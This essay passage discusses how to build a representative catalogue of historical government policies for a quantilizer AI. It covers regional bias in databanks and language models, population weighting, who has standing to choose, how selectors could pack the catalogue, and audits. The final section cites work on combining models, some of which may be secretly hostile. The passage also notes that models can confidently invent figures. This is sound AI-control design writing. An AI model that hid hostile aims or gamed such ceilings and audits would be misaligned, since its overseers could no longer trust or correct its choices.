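Builders who want to go beyond national archives would probably turn to cliodynamics, a field that builds mathematical models of history and tests them against data from many societies. Seshat is its main databank. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed 127 works from the field, of which 119 are in English, six in Russian and two in Spanish. Among the 112 works whose authors' countries they could identify, 60% have an author at an institution in the United States. Only five of the 127 have an author affiliated in Latin America, Spain or Portugal. Two works study a Latin American case, and only one of them, on Chile's 2019 uprising, was written in the region.

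Most works with a geographical focus compare societies across several continents. Of the 32 that focus on a single region, 22 deal with Europe, the Mediterranean, Russia or the United States. Three deal with China, one with South Asia, and none with Southeast Asia or Oceania. The review did not cover publications in Chinese or Arabic, so it may miss relevant work, but builders who read only English would miss it too.

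Seshat itself is influential. Of the 127 works, 38 (29.9%) engage with it, and 16 of those use it as their data source. Only two of its 35 sampling areas are in Northern America, but its research assistants rely mostly on English-language scholarship, and a board of academics chooses the variables. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos also report that Seshat's polities tend to be larger and more complex than those in comparable databases, and that one scholar has used the Inca case to question how Seshat represents sovereignty.

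They offer two explanations for the near-absence of Latin America. Researchers there may lack training in quantitative history and face pressure to publish in English, or the field may not ask the questions that matter to them. The second is more troubling for builders, who can pay for more records and translators, but new records will add little if the categories leave out what a tradition considers important about government.

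Builders can at least find the gaps in Seshat's coverage by matching its entries to Cliopatria's historical maps, an exercise described in Culture Digital Skills' *Mapping Seshat data to historical polities with Cliopatria*. The comparison shows which polities Seshat lacks and whether they cluster in particular regions or periods.

### What language models know about each region

No team of historians could read every archive, so builders would probably use language models to translate documents, classify policies and fill gaps. The catalogue would then be less reliable for any region the models handle poorly.

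Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, turned Seshat's records into multiple-choice questions and tested seven models on them in August 2024. Each question asked whether something, such as writing, was present or absent in a given society, and whether historians had direct evidence or only an inference. Guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46% overall, with 49% on Latin America, 44% on Europe, 43% on sub-Saharan Africa and 38% on Oceania. Europe was not the models' best region, so "Western" is too crude a description of the bias. The scores also measure agreement with a databank built mostly from English sources, so a model trained on better Arabic or Chinese scholarship could score lower because of it.

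These models are now old, and newer ones do much better on some historical tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a public record of answers to the benchmark, lists only seven models, and *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that researchers had not systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks. But in *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues gave eight models the history papers from Poland's school-leaving exams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 96%, compared with an average of 44% for students, and did almost equally well on Polish and world history. The other six models scored between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history.

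The best models may therefore have closed the gap for a well-documented European country at school level, but it seems to persist elsewhere. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can recall complete lists of facts, every family of models did worse on Africa and Asia than on the Americas and Europe. North America accounts for 78% of the test, so a model could earn a high overall score while knowing little about the other continents. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) warns that models may invent figures about poorly documented countries and state them confidently. If a model invented a grain reserve for a policy catalogue, readers could not tell from the entry that it was false.

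Coding documents is a separate skill, with its own regional differences in accuracy. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on labelling descriptions of rituals. Six were more accurate for some parts of the world than for others, and several did worst on texts about North America. Builders should therefore have specialists check a sample of codes from every region instead of assuming that models are always less accurate outside the West. They should also use tests rooted in other traditions, such as *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has 400 expert-written questions based on China's imperial examinations.

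### Whose values language models reflect

If builders ask a model what an undocumented government would have done, the answer will depend on the model's picture of that society's values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when researchers ask models to answer as a "typical person", the answers resemble those from Catholic European countries and vary less than real people's answers.

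Models reproduce a country's values much more accurately when the prompt names the country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares four models with the World Values Survey, which has measured attitudes in many countries over several decades. It places 40 countries on a map with two axes, one running from religious to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia, and the models' answers were on average 4.5 to 7 years behind a country's latest survey.

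The models do worse on everyday behaviour. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 situations, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various places. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size, and often misjudged which societies were stricter. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. These were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, so the default seems to be a model's estimate of American norms. The World Values Survey is much discussed online, which may be why models reproduce it better than unwritten rules.

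Underestimating the differences between societies could almost remove unusual policies from a reference distribution. Suppose governments adopt communal land ownership only where support for sharing is at least two standard deviations above the world average. If support follows a bell curve, 2.3% of governments would adopt it, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose it up to 23% of the time. A model that halved the differences between societies would place the same threshold four standard deviations above the average. The policy's probability would fall to about 0.003%, and the quantilizer could choose it at most 0.03% of the time.

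A model's advice also reflects values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points in Nigeria, but in Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist, perhaps because the models relied on an outdated stereotype. Two other language models scored the advice and agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

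Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States had the voting record farthest from all four models' votes in this century. DeepSeek was closest to France, and the other three were closest to Russia. Resolutions often declare attractive principles, such as a right to food, so a model's vote may reflect the wording rather than what a government would have to do. Even so, builders can't infer a model's politics from the country where it was made.

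### Three traditions that standard lists handle badly

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy united five nations, and later six, in what is now New York State. Speakers passed on its founding law, the Great Law of Peace, orally, using belts of shell beads to aid memory. A database of written constitutions would exclude such a law. The confederacy also does not fit Kemp's definition of a state, because its Grand Council did not extract revenue by force. Seshat does sample the Finger Lakes, part of the confederacy's homeland, but it mostly records whether a society had particular institutions.

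A fuller record of Haudenosaunee government would add several unusual policies. Senior women, called clan mothers, chose the chiefs and could remove them. The council acted jointly only when all the nations agreed. After a killing, the killer's relatives could offer gifts to the victim's family to prevent a feud. The record would also include the harm Haudenosaunee forces did when they destroyed the neighbouring Wendat confederacy in 1649.

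A catalogue of rulers' decrees would miss most Islamic law on contracts, inheritance and property, because scholars worked out these rules from the Quran and reports of the Prophet's conduct, and judges applied them. The most useful policy it would omit is probably the waqf, an endowment in which a founder gave land or shops whose rents supported a hospital or school indefinitely. In principle, no later ruler could seize them. This arrangement protects a public service from budget cuts, but the founder's fixed instructions can also keep money going to a purpose that no longer matters.

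Chinese famine relief left abundant records, but a database that records only whether a state stored food would reduce them to a single "yes". In the 18th century, Qing officials measured a failed harvest in tenths of the normal crop to decide how much tax to waive and how much relief to provide. Inspectors listed the households in need and graded them by poverty. Public granaries bought grain after good harvests and sold it cheaply when prices rose. An AI could copy these rules far more easily than a general commitment to prevent hunger. It would also need the later history, because the granaries decayed in the 19th century and roughly ten million people died in the drought famine of 1876–79.

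### What "representative" could mean

Builders who promise a representative catalogue could mean that it weights each tradition by its share of the world's population. They could also mean that it contains as many different ways of governing as possible, or that it gives every tradition a minimum weight, however few people belong to it.

Weighting traditions by population treats people equally and stops a well-documented country from dominating, but it gives very little weight to small traditions, however distinctive they are. Selecting for variety gives those traditions more weight. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand govern in similar ways, so they might share one place in the reference set, while the Haudenosaunee would have their own. The AI would then have more options to choose from, but a policy's probability would no longer reflect how common it was.

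Guaranteeing each tradition a minimum weight protects small traditions, but it can also increase the risk of disaster by an amount that builders can calculate. Suppose a tradition with 0.5% of the world's people adopts an excellent policy 20% of the time, and no other tradition ever adopts it. If weights match population, the policy has a probability of 0.1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose it at most 1% of the time. A minimum weight of 5% raises that limit to 10%. If 2% of the tradition's policies were disastrous, the most they could add to the probability of choosing a disastrous policy would also rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

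If every tradition were guaranteed a minimum share of the reference, splitting a tradition would increase its influence, just as splitting an empire does when every polity counts equally. If Sunni and Shia law each had a minimum, Catholics and Protestants could demand the same. Builders should therefore fix the list of traditions before they know which policies each one would contribute.

The three aims suit different stages of the work. Variety is the best guide to which archives to translate first, because unfamiliar traditions add the most evidence and options. Population is a reasonable basis for the initial weights, and a modest minimum weight can then keep small traditions from disappearing.

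### Re-weighting by population

To match population, builders multiply each record by a weight:

weight = share of population / share of records.

A region with 18% of the people and 3% of the records gets a weight of 18/3 = 6. Poulsen and DeDeo warn that without such a correction, a model will make heavily studied cultures look more stable and more natural than the rest.

The table applies the formula to an invented catalogue of 1,000 records from three regions. Its last column shows how much the estimated disaster rate rises if a coder marks one harmless policy as a disaster.

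| Region | Share of people | Records | Weight of each record | Effect of one false disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 800 | 0.375 | 0.04 points |
| B | 52% | 170 | 3.1 | 0.3 points |
| C | 18% | 30 | 6 | 0.6 points |

One coding mistake in region C affects the ceiling on disasters as much as 16 in region A. When q is 0.1, wrongly recording a disaster there raises the ceiling by 6 percentage points. Overlooking a real disaster lowers it by the same amount, and this is more dangerous because it makes the AI look safer than it is. Both errors are also more likely in region C, where there are few specialists and language models contain less relevant information.

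By Kish's formula, the weights also reduce the information in the 1,000 records to that of about 360 equally weighted ones, even if the records are all independent. If none of region C's 30 policies ended in disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as 9.5%. That uncertainty alone could add 17 percentage points to the ceiling.

Builders could cap the weight at 3, which would halve the effect of a mistake but also cut region C's share from 18% to 9%. Collecting more records is better. With 180 records from region C instead of 30, one false disaster would add only 0.1 points, and the region would keep its full share.

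The formula also has to specify which year's population it uses. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people today but had less than a tenth in 1900. If region C had 8% of the world's people in 1900, its records from that year would get a weight of 2.7 instead of 6. Using the population at the time fits the aim of counting the people who lived under each policy. A separate argument would be needed for using today's population, since that gives more influence to the ancestors of people who are now numerous.

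### Whether "Western" is a usable category

Colonial rule makes it hard to say which tradition a policy belongs to. British officials drafted the Indian Penal Code of 1860, and independent India kept it until 2024. An AI's builder could call it Western because of its authors or Indian because Indian parliaments chose to keep and amend it. Western officials also borrowed ideas from elsewhere. In the 1930s, Henry Wallace, the US secretary of agriculture, took the name and much of the idea of his "ever-normal granary" from China.

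Builders can record who drafted each policy, who could repeal it, and where it applied, rather than sorting whole countries into Western and non-Western. The Indian code would then count as a British decision until 1947 and an Indian one afterwards. Builders could divide the weight of a policy with mixed origins between traditions. Some of these divisions will be arbitrary, so builders should check whether different divisions would change the AI's choices.

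### Practices that a tradition's own members reject

A wider catalogue could import harmful customs along with useful ones. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, found a small effect of this kind in five older language models. Those whose answers were further from Western values were 2% to 4% more likely to produce outputs that violated human rights, especially on gender. Some agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is. The researchers compared the answers with regional human rights charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa as well as the Universal Declaration, so they were not simply measuring distance from the West.

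The finding supports screening policies one by one, as a list of forbidden acts does, but not leaving out whole traditions. Western archives need the same screening, since they contain slave codes and laws that gave husbands control of their wives' property. Traditions also have their own reformers. Ahmad Bey, the ruler of Tunis, abolished slavery there in 1846, two years before France finally abolished it in its colonies. A catalogue that included Tunisian slavery but not its abolition would misrepresent Tunisia and could lead a builder to think that only outsiders objected to slavery there.

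### Records that speak for rulers

Adding more countries will not bring in more points of view if every new document reflects the views of those in power. Qing officials had reason to report full granaries even when they weren't full. In parts of colonial Africa, British administrators wrote down "customary law" largely from what chiefs and elders told them, and these men often described customs that strengthened their own control over women and the young. An AI that learned from such a code could treat rules that served these men as what the whole community wanted.

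Other documents can correct some of this. Ottoman court registers record disputes brought by women, Christians and Jews as well as Muslim men. Petitions, songs and oral histories can show which policies people resented, though they rarely show how common a policy was. Builders could use official records to establish what a government did and these other sources to judge the harm.

Living members of a tradition can also help, but they may disagree about who speaks for it. In 1924, Canada replaced the hereditary Haudenosaunee council at Grand River in Ontario with an elected one. Both councils still exist, so a builder who wanted the community's view of a policy would have to decide which to ask.

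## Who has the right to make the selection

AI developers settle a dispute over who may speak for other people when they choose between the two councils at Grand River, between democracies and autocracies, or between ministers and voters. They could try to avoid this by letting society decide, but they would first have to decide who belongs to society.

### Three decisions that come before any vote

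In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020, first published online in 2017), Seth Baum argues that designers who want an AI to follow society's values must decide three things in advance: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those people value) and aggregation (how to combine the answers). Society has no single view for an AI to discover, because different choices on these three matters produce different views.

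In building a reference distribution, standing is the choice of which polities and periods to include and whether to count rulers or citizens. Measurement is the choice of whether to look at laws, years of government or survey answers. Aggregation is the choice of weights. In the earlier example of an empire and twenty small states, changing the weights moved the ceiling on disasters from 2.4% to 8.4%.

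How the builders measure people's views can reverse the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people care about the future, in which the annual discount rate ranged from −6% to infinity. Much of the variation seemed to come from the researchers' methods. At a rate of 5%, a harm fifty years away counts about one-eleventh as much as the same harm today. At −6% it counts 22 times as much, and at an infinite rate it doesn't count at all. Citizens might therefore accept or reject a farming policy that slowly exhausts the soil, depending on how the builders asked them.

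Aggregation can leave the outcome to whoever runs the vote. Suppose three equally large groups of citizens rank three possible catalogues.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Democracies only | Recent decades | All of history |
| Y | Recent decades | All of history | Democracies only |
| Z | All of history | Democracies only | Recent decades |

Two of the three groups prefer democracies to recent decades, two prefer recent decades to all of history, and two prefer all of history to democracies. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If the chair holds a vote between two of the options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, the third option always wins.

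Designers cannot pass these decisions to the AI or to the voters, because somebody has to set up the process before it can produce an answer. Baum points out that American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, 2025) similarly argues that combining people's views still requires moral commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often out of sight.

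### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this difficulty the boundary problem. A group cannot vote on who belongs to it unless it already has members. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved it in referendums, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and a referendum on who should vote would only have raised the same question about who could vote in it.

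The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, and Whelan called the make-up of the group a "logically prior matter". In 2007, Robert Goodin called this the problem of constituting the demos, the people who rule in a democracy. He argued that nobody can list the people a decision will affect until they know the decision, which depends on who makes it. On this view, the only consistent answer is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world.

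Goodin's argument applies closely to a reference distribution. People downstream have a stake in the AI's choices if the catalogue includes governments that dammed rivers without consulting their neighbours, but may have none if it leaves those governments out. The builders therefore help determine who is affected before anyone has a say.

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini sets out three main principles for determining who gets a say in a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only the people the decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives it to those subject to the decision, and the affinity principle gives it to those who share national, social or cultural ties. Suppose 10 million people live upstream on a river and 40 million live downstream in another country. The upstream government wants its AI's catalogue to include unilateral dam-building, which 70% of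 people upstream and 20% of those downstream support. The proposal passes with 70% if only the upstream population votes, but fails with 30% if everyone along the river votes.

The all-affected principle is the more intuitive one, but it has serious problems. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one, but objects that a principle that includes almost everyone cannot draw boundaries. If people's interests entitle them to a say, it is also unclear why everyone should have an equal say. A farmer who would lose a house to a dam has more at stake than a taxpayer who would pay a few cents towards it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, examine whether the principle allows or even requires unequal votes. They also ask whether it covers only people a decision will actually affect, or also those it will probably or possibly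 affect.

Other theorists have stopped looking for a single rule. The political theorist Andreas Bengtson considers both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles groundless and prefers to decide who gets a say according to the values at stake. Some philosophers would let any group govern itself as long as it does not harm outsiders, who on this view need protection more than votes. Others defend existing states because their citizens already treat one another as equals and feel some solidarity.

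Arrhenius does not share Whelan's pessimism. Democracy can be a method, such as holding a referendum, or an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. People can't use a method to choose its own voters, but they can use the ideal to judge whether one electorate is fairer than another. This is the most useful reply for builders because, although they can't justify their first choice of participants by a vote, they can publish reasons for it that others can challenge.

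Builders should be wary of starting with a small group and promising to enlarge it later. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that voters have a reason to resist extending the vote, since every new voter dilutes their power. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper trusted that middle-class men who gained the vote would help workers gain it too. Once those men had the vote, they wanted to protect the institutions they used to attack. Builders who plan to widen participation should set the date and terms before the first group meets.

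### The unborn and the dead

About 130 million babies are born each year, so a catalogue that an AI used for fifty years would affect more than 6 billion people who were not alive when somebody chose it. They can take part in the choice only through proxies, and choosing the proxies raises the boundary problem again. If each unborn person had one vote, the proxies could also outvote the living by representing enough future generations.

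In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that the principle doesn't require the participation of future people, because people today cannot affect anyone who will live several generations from now, apart from descendants whom ordinary family concern already covers. A familiar argument for such claims is that a major policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. People born after a ruinous policy cannot complain that it made them worse off, since they would not otherwise exist. But they would still inherit poor soil and an empty treasury, and an AI's builder has reason to avoid that, whoever those people turn out to be.

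A catalogue that expires is probably better protection than a proxy. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years. If an AI's authority to use a catalogue lapsed after ten or twenty years, people born in the meantime could take part in later choices. Expiry wouldn't prevent irreversible harm, so the builders would still need to prohibit policies that could cause it.

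The dead made most of the decisions in any long catalogue, but the AI will hardly affect them. It is better to treat their decisions as evidence than as votes. The AI's builder might think that counting past governments gives our ancestors a vote, much as G. K. Chesterton in 1908 praised tradition as "the democracy of the dead". But an engineer can learn from a Roman aqueduct without owing the Romans a say in the next one, and giving a dead ruler's decisions no weight does not wrong him.

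Counting the views of the dead can nevertheless correct an injustice. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of humanity if colonizers had not killed so many of them. These peoples tend to give more moral weight to nature and to future generations. An AI that polled only people now alive would therefore reward the victors with extra influence. A historical catalogue can include the governments that colonizers destroyed, where records survive.

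### Five bodies that could choose

| Body | Main claim to legitimacy | Characteristic abuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Technical knowledge | Favouring policies that suit its business |
| A national government | Consent of its voters, if it has any | Favouring governments like itself |
| An international body | Consent of many states | Trading votes to protect rulers |
| A world assembly chosen by lottery | Equal chance for every person | Steering by the organizers |
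| Several bodies with vetoes | Protection for minorities | Blocking agreement to extract concessions |

If nobody else makes the selection, the developer will. It knows how the weights affect the AI's behaviour, but the people who will live under the policies did not appoint it and usually cannot dismiss it. It might leave out governments that broke up monopolies, giving incomplete records as the reason. Baum expects extensive biases in AI systems designed to maximize shareholder value.

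An elected government has a much better claim to choose for its own country, since voters can remove it. It has no such claim over foreigners, and even at home it can pick the precedents that suit it. Baum gives the example of American parties, whose positions on statehood for the District of Columbia match their electoral interests. A ruling party could likewise choose the decades when it governed as the reference period. An unelected government's claim rests mainly on being in power.

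An international body could represent people on both sides of a border, but its members would normally be governments. V-Dem classifies just over half of all countries as autocracies. With one vote per country, autocracies could give autocratic policies full weight without the support of any democracy. Weighting votes by population would not solve this, because autocracies also govern most of the world's people.

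Choosing the people who make the selection by lottery would bypass governments. In 2021, the organizers of a Global Assembly on climate chose 100 people from around the world this way. An assembly of that size has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of humanity. With 1,000 members, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, but a nation of 100,000 people would still get a seat only about once in 80 draws. The organizers could influence the result, as in any citizens' assembly, and most members would know little about medieval law or survival analysis.

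Vetoes would protect small nations better, but they make agreement difficult. If five bodies each independently approve 80% of proposals, only 33% of proposals pass all five. In Poland's old parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel its decisions, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. The form of the veto also matters, because five bodies that could each strike a fifth of the catalogue could together remove all of it.

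For an AI that serves one country, it is probably best to let the elected legislature choose the catalogue and a randomly chosen assembly reject it if it wishes. The developer would carry out the choice, and a ban on policies that seriously injure outsiders would protect people who have no vote. If the legislature and the assembly cannot agree, the AI should have no authority to choose policies, so that neither gains by stalling. No existing body has a comparable claim to choose the catalogue for an AI that acts across borders. A treaty that a world assembly could reject would be better than a developer's decision, though autocracies would still help write the treaty.

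### How to pack a reference distribution

Baum's 2024 paper examines how people could manipulate an AI that follows society's values. They can interfere with its design, for example by giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions or drawing group boundaries the way politicians gerrymander districts. They can also change the society that the AI measures, by killing rivals or forcing them to assimilate. A designer may also pick a defensible rule because of the result it will produce.

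Suppose an official wants an AI to be able to recommend rule by decree. An honestly compiled catalogue has 100 equally weighted polities. Ten of them chose rule by decree in 20% of their decisions, and the other 90 never did. The official makes three changes to the catalogue, each with a respectable reason.

| Change | Stated reason | Probability of rule by decree | Highest chance of picking it at q = 0.1 |
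|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% | 20% |
| Remove 40 polities that never used it | Their records are poor | 3.3% | 33% |
| Split each of the ten users into three | They lasted for centuries | 7.5% | 75% |
| Count every renewal of a decree | Each one was a decision | 15% | No limit |

The last change raises the share of decrees among the ten governments' decisions from 20% to 40%. The official has forged nothing, and scholars have used similar rules for honest purposes.

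Disclosure can reveal this if it covers the rules as well as the final list. The builders should publish their criteria before anyone calculates which policies the catalogue favours, and log every later change with its author and reason. Auditors can then reverse the changes. Reversing one change at a time lowers the final probability from 15% to 10% if they restore the 40 polities, 6.7% if they merge the split polities, or 7.5% if they ignore renewals. It returns to 2% only if they reverse all three, so auditors need to test the rules in combination.

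Auditors can also check whether an exclusion looks neutral. If the official had removed 40 of the 100 polities at random, the chance of keeping all ten that used decrees would have been about 1 in 230. Governments that rule by decree may happen to keep better records, so this doesn't prove cheating, but it is a good reason to hold those ten to the same standard of record-keeping.

Anyone affected by the AI's policies, including foreigners, should be able to appeal to a body that the selectors do not control. That body should be able to suspend the AI's use of the catalogue while it investigates. It would need a standard for distinguishing manipulation from reform, because reformers also change the result when they add a neglected polity. Baum points out that society's aggregate values cannot be that standard, because manipulation changes them. A court could examine whether the builders applied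 their published rules consistently and whether those rules unfairly left people out.

These safeguards have limits. Hackers could alter the weights after the audit, so inspectors must check that the AI is using the catalogue the builders published. A government could burn its archives or pass thousands of trivial laws to increase its share, although fixing each polity's weight in advance prevents the second tactic from working. An authoritarian state could also carry out the whole procedure for show. Baum compares this to a sham election, which makes it look as if people consented to an outcome their rulers had already arranged.

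### What governments said in November 2026

Governments have begun to discuss who should control AI, but none has addressed the selection of a reference distribution. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for the public good. Burnham wants AI to do "what we want" and elected governments to shape its future. His proposal favours national governments over developers, but it leaves open who "we" are, and several G20 members are autocracies.

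At talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September they had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

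Human control would be compatible with almost any choice of reference governments, periods and decision-makers. An AI that copied only absolute monarchs would be under human control if an official approved each decree.

### Whether a good result matters more than a fair procedure

Some people would care more about how well the AI governs than about who chooses. Suppose a panel of experts selects a catalogue with a disaster rate of 0.5%, while a world assembly selects one with a rate of 1%. At q = 0.1, the ceilings on the AI's disaster rate are 5% and 10%. It seems perverse to accept twice the risk of famine or war so that more people can take part in the choice.

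The argument is sound if everyone knows the two rates, but those rates would have to come from history. Researchers would need roughly 4,700 independent cases from each catalogue to distinguish 0.5% from 1% by the usual statistical standards, far more than history is likely to contain for wars and famines, so the experts would be asking people to trust their judgement instead. They would also have to decide what counts as a disaster, and a panel of landowners, for example, might not count an eviction.

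Baum identifies a related tension in the case for consulting society. Some people favour consultation because everyone deserves a say, and others because large groups tend to reach better answers. The second argument is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from outside the group. But that standard is itself a moral view, and consultation was meant to keep designers from imposing their moral views.

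Participation also affects results. Elected governments have neglected people whose votes they did not need, as in the famines in Bengal and Bihar, and a panel that answers to nobody has even less reason to notice such people. Baum's suggested hybrid, which lets people choose wherever their choice does not seriously reduce welfare, is therefore sensible. The builders would not put the list of forbidden acts to a vote, but they would let the people who will live with the result choose between two plausible catalogues.

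## Combining the choices and testing the result

Suppose an elected legislature wants an AI to choose the country's response to a new respiratory virus. The legislature has approved rules for the catalogue and required that the AI's chance of causing a disaster be at most 3%. This example uses invented numbers to show how the separate choices fit together.

### Building the catalogue

The builders count packages. A package is all the measures that one government had in force together during one phase of an epidemic, including any decision to do nothing. The builders classify a package as a disaster if it led to a famine, an armed revolt, lasting rule by decree or the death of more than a tenth of the population.

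For recent cases, the builders could start with COVID AMP, a dataset described in *Open data for COVID-19 policy analysis and mapping*. It holds nearly 50,000 policy measures, with their original text, from 150 countries and 359 provinces, cities and other areas between January 2020 and June 2022. The builders would still have to group these measures into packages, find out what each package led to, and collect older cases from historians.

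Suppose they find 3,000 packages. They remove 100 that contain forbidden acts, such as the burning of hundreds of Jews in Strasbourg in 1349 after Jews were falsely accused of causing the plague. Randomly selected groups of citizens then remove another 600 by rejecting several kinds of package, including any that seal off a district without supplying food. The remaining 2,300 packages include six disasters.

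| Source | Packages | Disasters | Uncorrected disaster rate | Corrected disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent democracies | 1,500 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Recent autocracies | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Older governments | 200 | 2 | 1% | 1.33% |

The builders correct the disaster rate for democracies by weighting each tradition by its population. Europe and North America supplied 1,000 of the 1,500 packages and none of the disasters, but half of the people lived elsewhere. The 500 packages from other regions, one of which was a disaster, therefore get half of the weight, and the rate becomes 0.5 × 1/500, or 0.1%.

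The correction for older governments accounts for lost records. Long-lived states supplied 150 packages and short-lived states 50, and each group had one disaster. Short-lived states were a third as likely to leave records, so each of their packages counts three times. The corrected disaster rate is (1 + 3)/(150 + 150), or 1.33%.

The builders also have to allow for correlation between packages from the same government. The 1,500 democratic packages come from 75 governments, 20 from each. If the correlation within each government is 0.5, the effective number of cases is about 130 after allowing for the unequal weights. Even if none of the packages had been a disaster, the true disaster rate could be as high as 2.3%.

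Finally, the builders put the autocracies and the older governments into a second, broader catalogue. They give autocracies 40% of the weight and older governments 60%, because quarantine has changed less over the centuries than most policies have. The broad catalogue's disaster rate is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 1.33%, or 1%. The builders now have two rival reference distributions, this broad one and a democratic one with a disaster rate of 0.1%.

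### A mixture or an overlap

The simplest way to combine the two is an equal mixture, which averages their disaster rates to 0.55%. With q at 0.1, the ceiling is 5.5%, which exceeds the legislature's limit.

The alternative is to keep only what the two catalogues share. For each policy, the builders take the lower of the two catalogues' probabilities. These add up to a total, Z, which is less than 1 unless the catalogues are identical, so the builders divide each one by Z to make them add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for five kinds of package, although a real calculation would use complete packages.

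| Kind of package | Democratic catalogue | Broad catalogue | Lowest | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and isolate | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Close schools | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Close borders | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Pay workers to stay home | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seal off whole cities | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 50% (Z) | 100% |

To find the overlap's ceiling, write Dᵢ(a) for the probability of policy a in catalogue i, and O(a) for its probability in the overlap. The lowest probability cannot exceed the probability in any one catalogue, so for every catalogue

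O(a) ≤ Dᵢ(a)/Z.

A quantilizer that draws from the overlap makes each policy at most 1/q times as likely as the overlap does, so

Q(a) ≤ O(a)/q ≤ Dᵢ(a)/(qZ).

Multiplying by the unmeasured cost c(a) and adding up over all policies gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/(qZ)) · Σ Dᵢ(a)·c(a).

This holds for every catalogue, including the safest. In the example, the safest catalogue has a disaster rate of 0.1%, so the overlap's disaster rate is at most 0.1%/(0.1 × 0.5), or 2%.

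The overlap protects builders who misjudge which governments to trust, because its ceiling is 2% whichever catalogue is safer. Builders who knew that the democratic catalogue was safer would have little use for the overlap, since that catalogue alone has a ceiling of 1%, and a mixture with only 10% of the broad catalogue has a ceiling of 1.9%. But if they guessed wrong and put 90% of the weight on the broad catalogue, the mixture's ceiling would be 9.1%.

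The method comes from work on language models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers a group of models, some of which may be secretly hostile. It proves that no other combination that always gives an answer has a better worst case than the overlap. Any different distribution must give some policy a higher probability than the overlap does. That policy is then more than 1/Z times as likely as in the catalogue that gives it the lowest probability, and it might account for all of that catalogue's harm.

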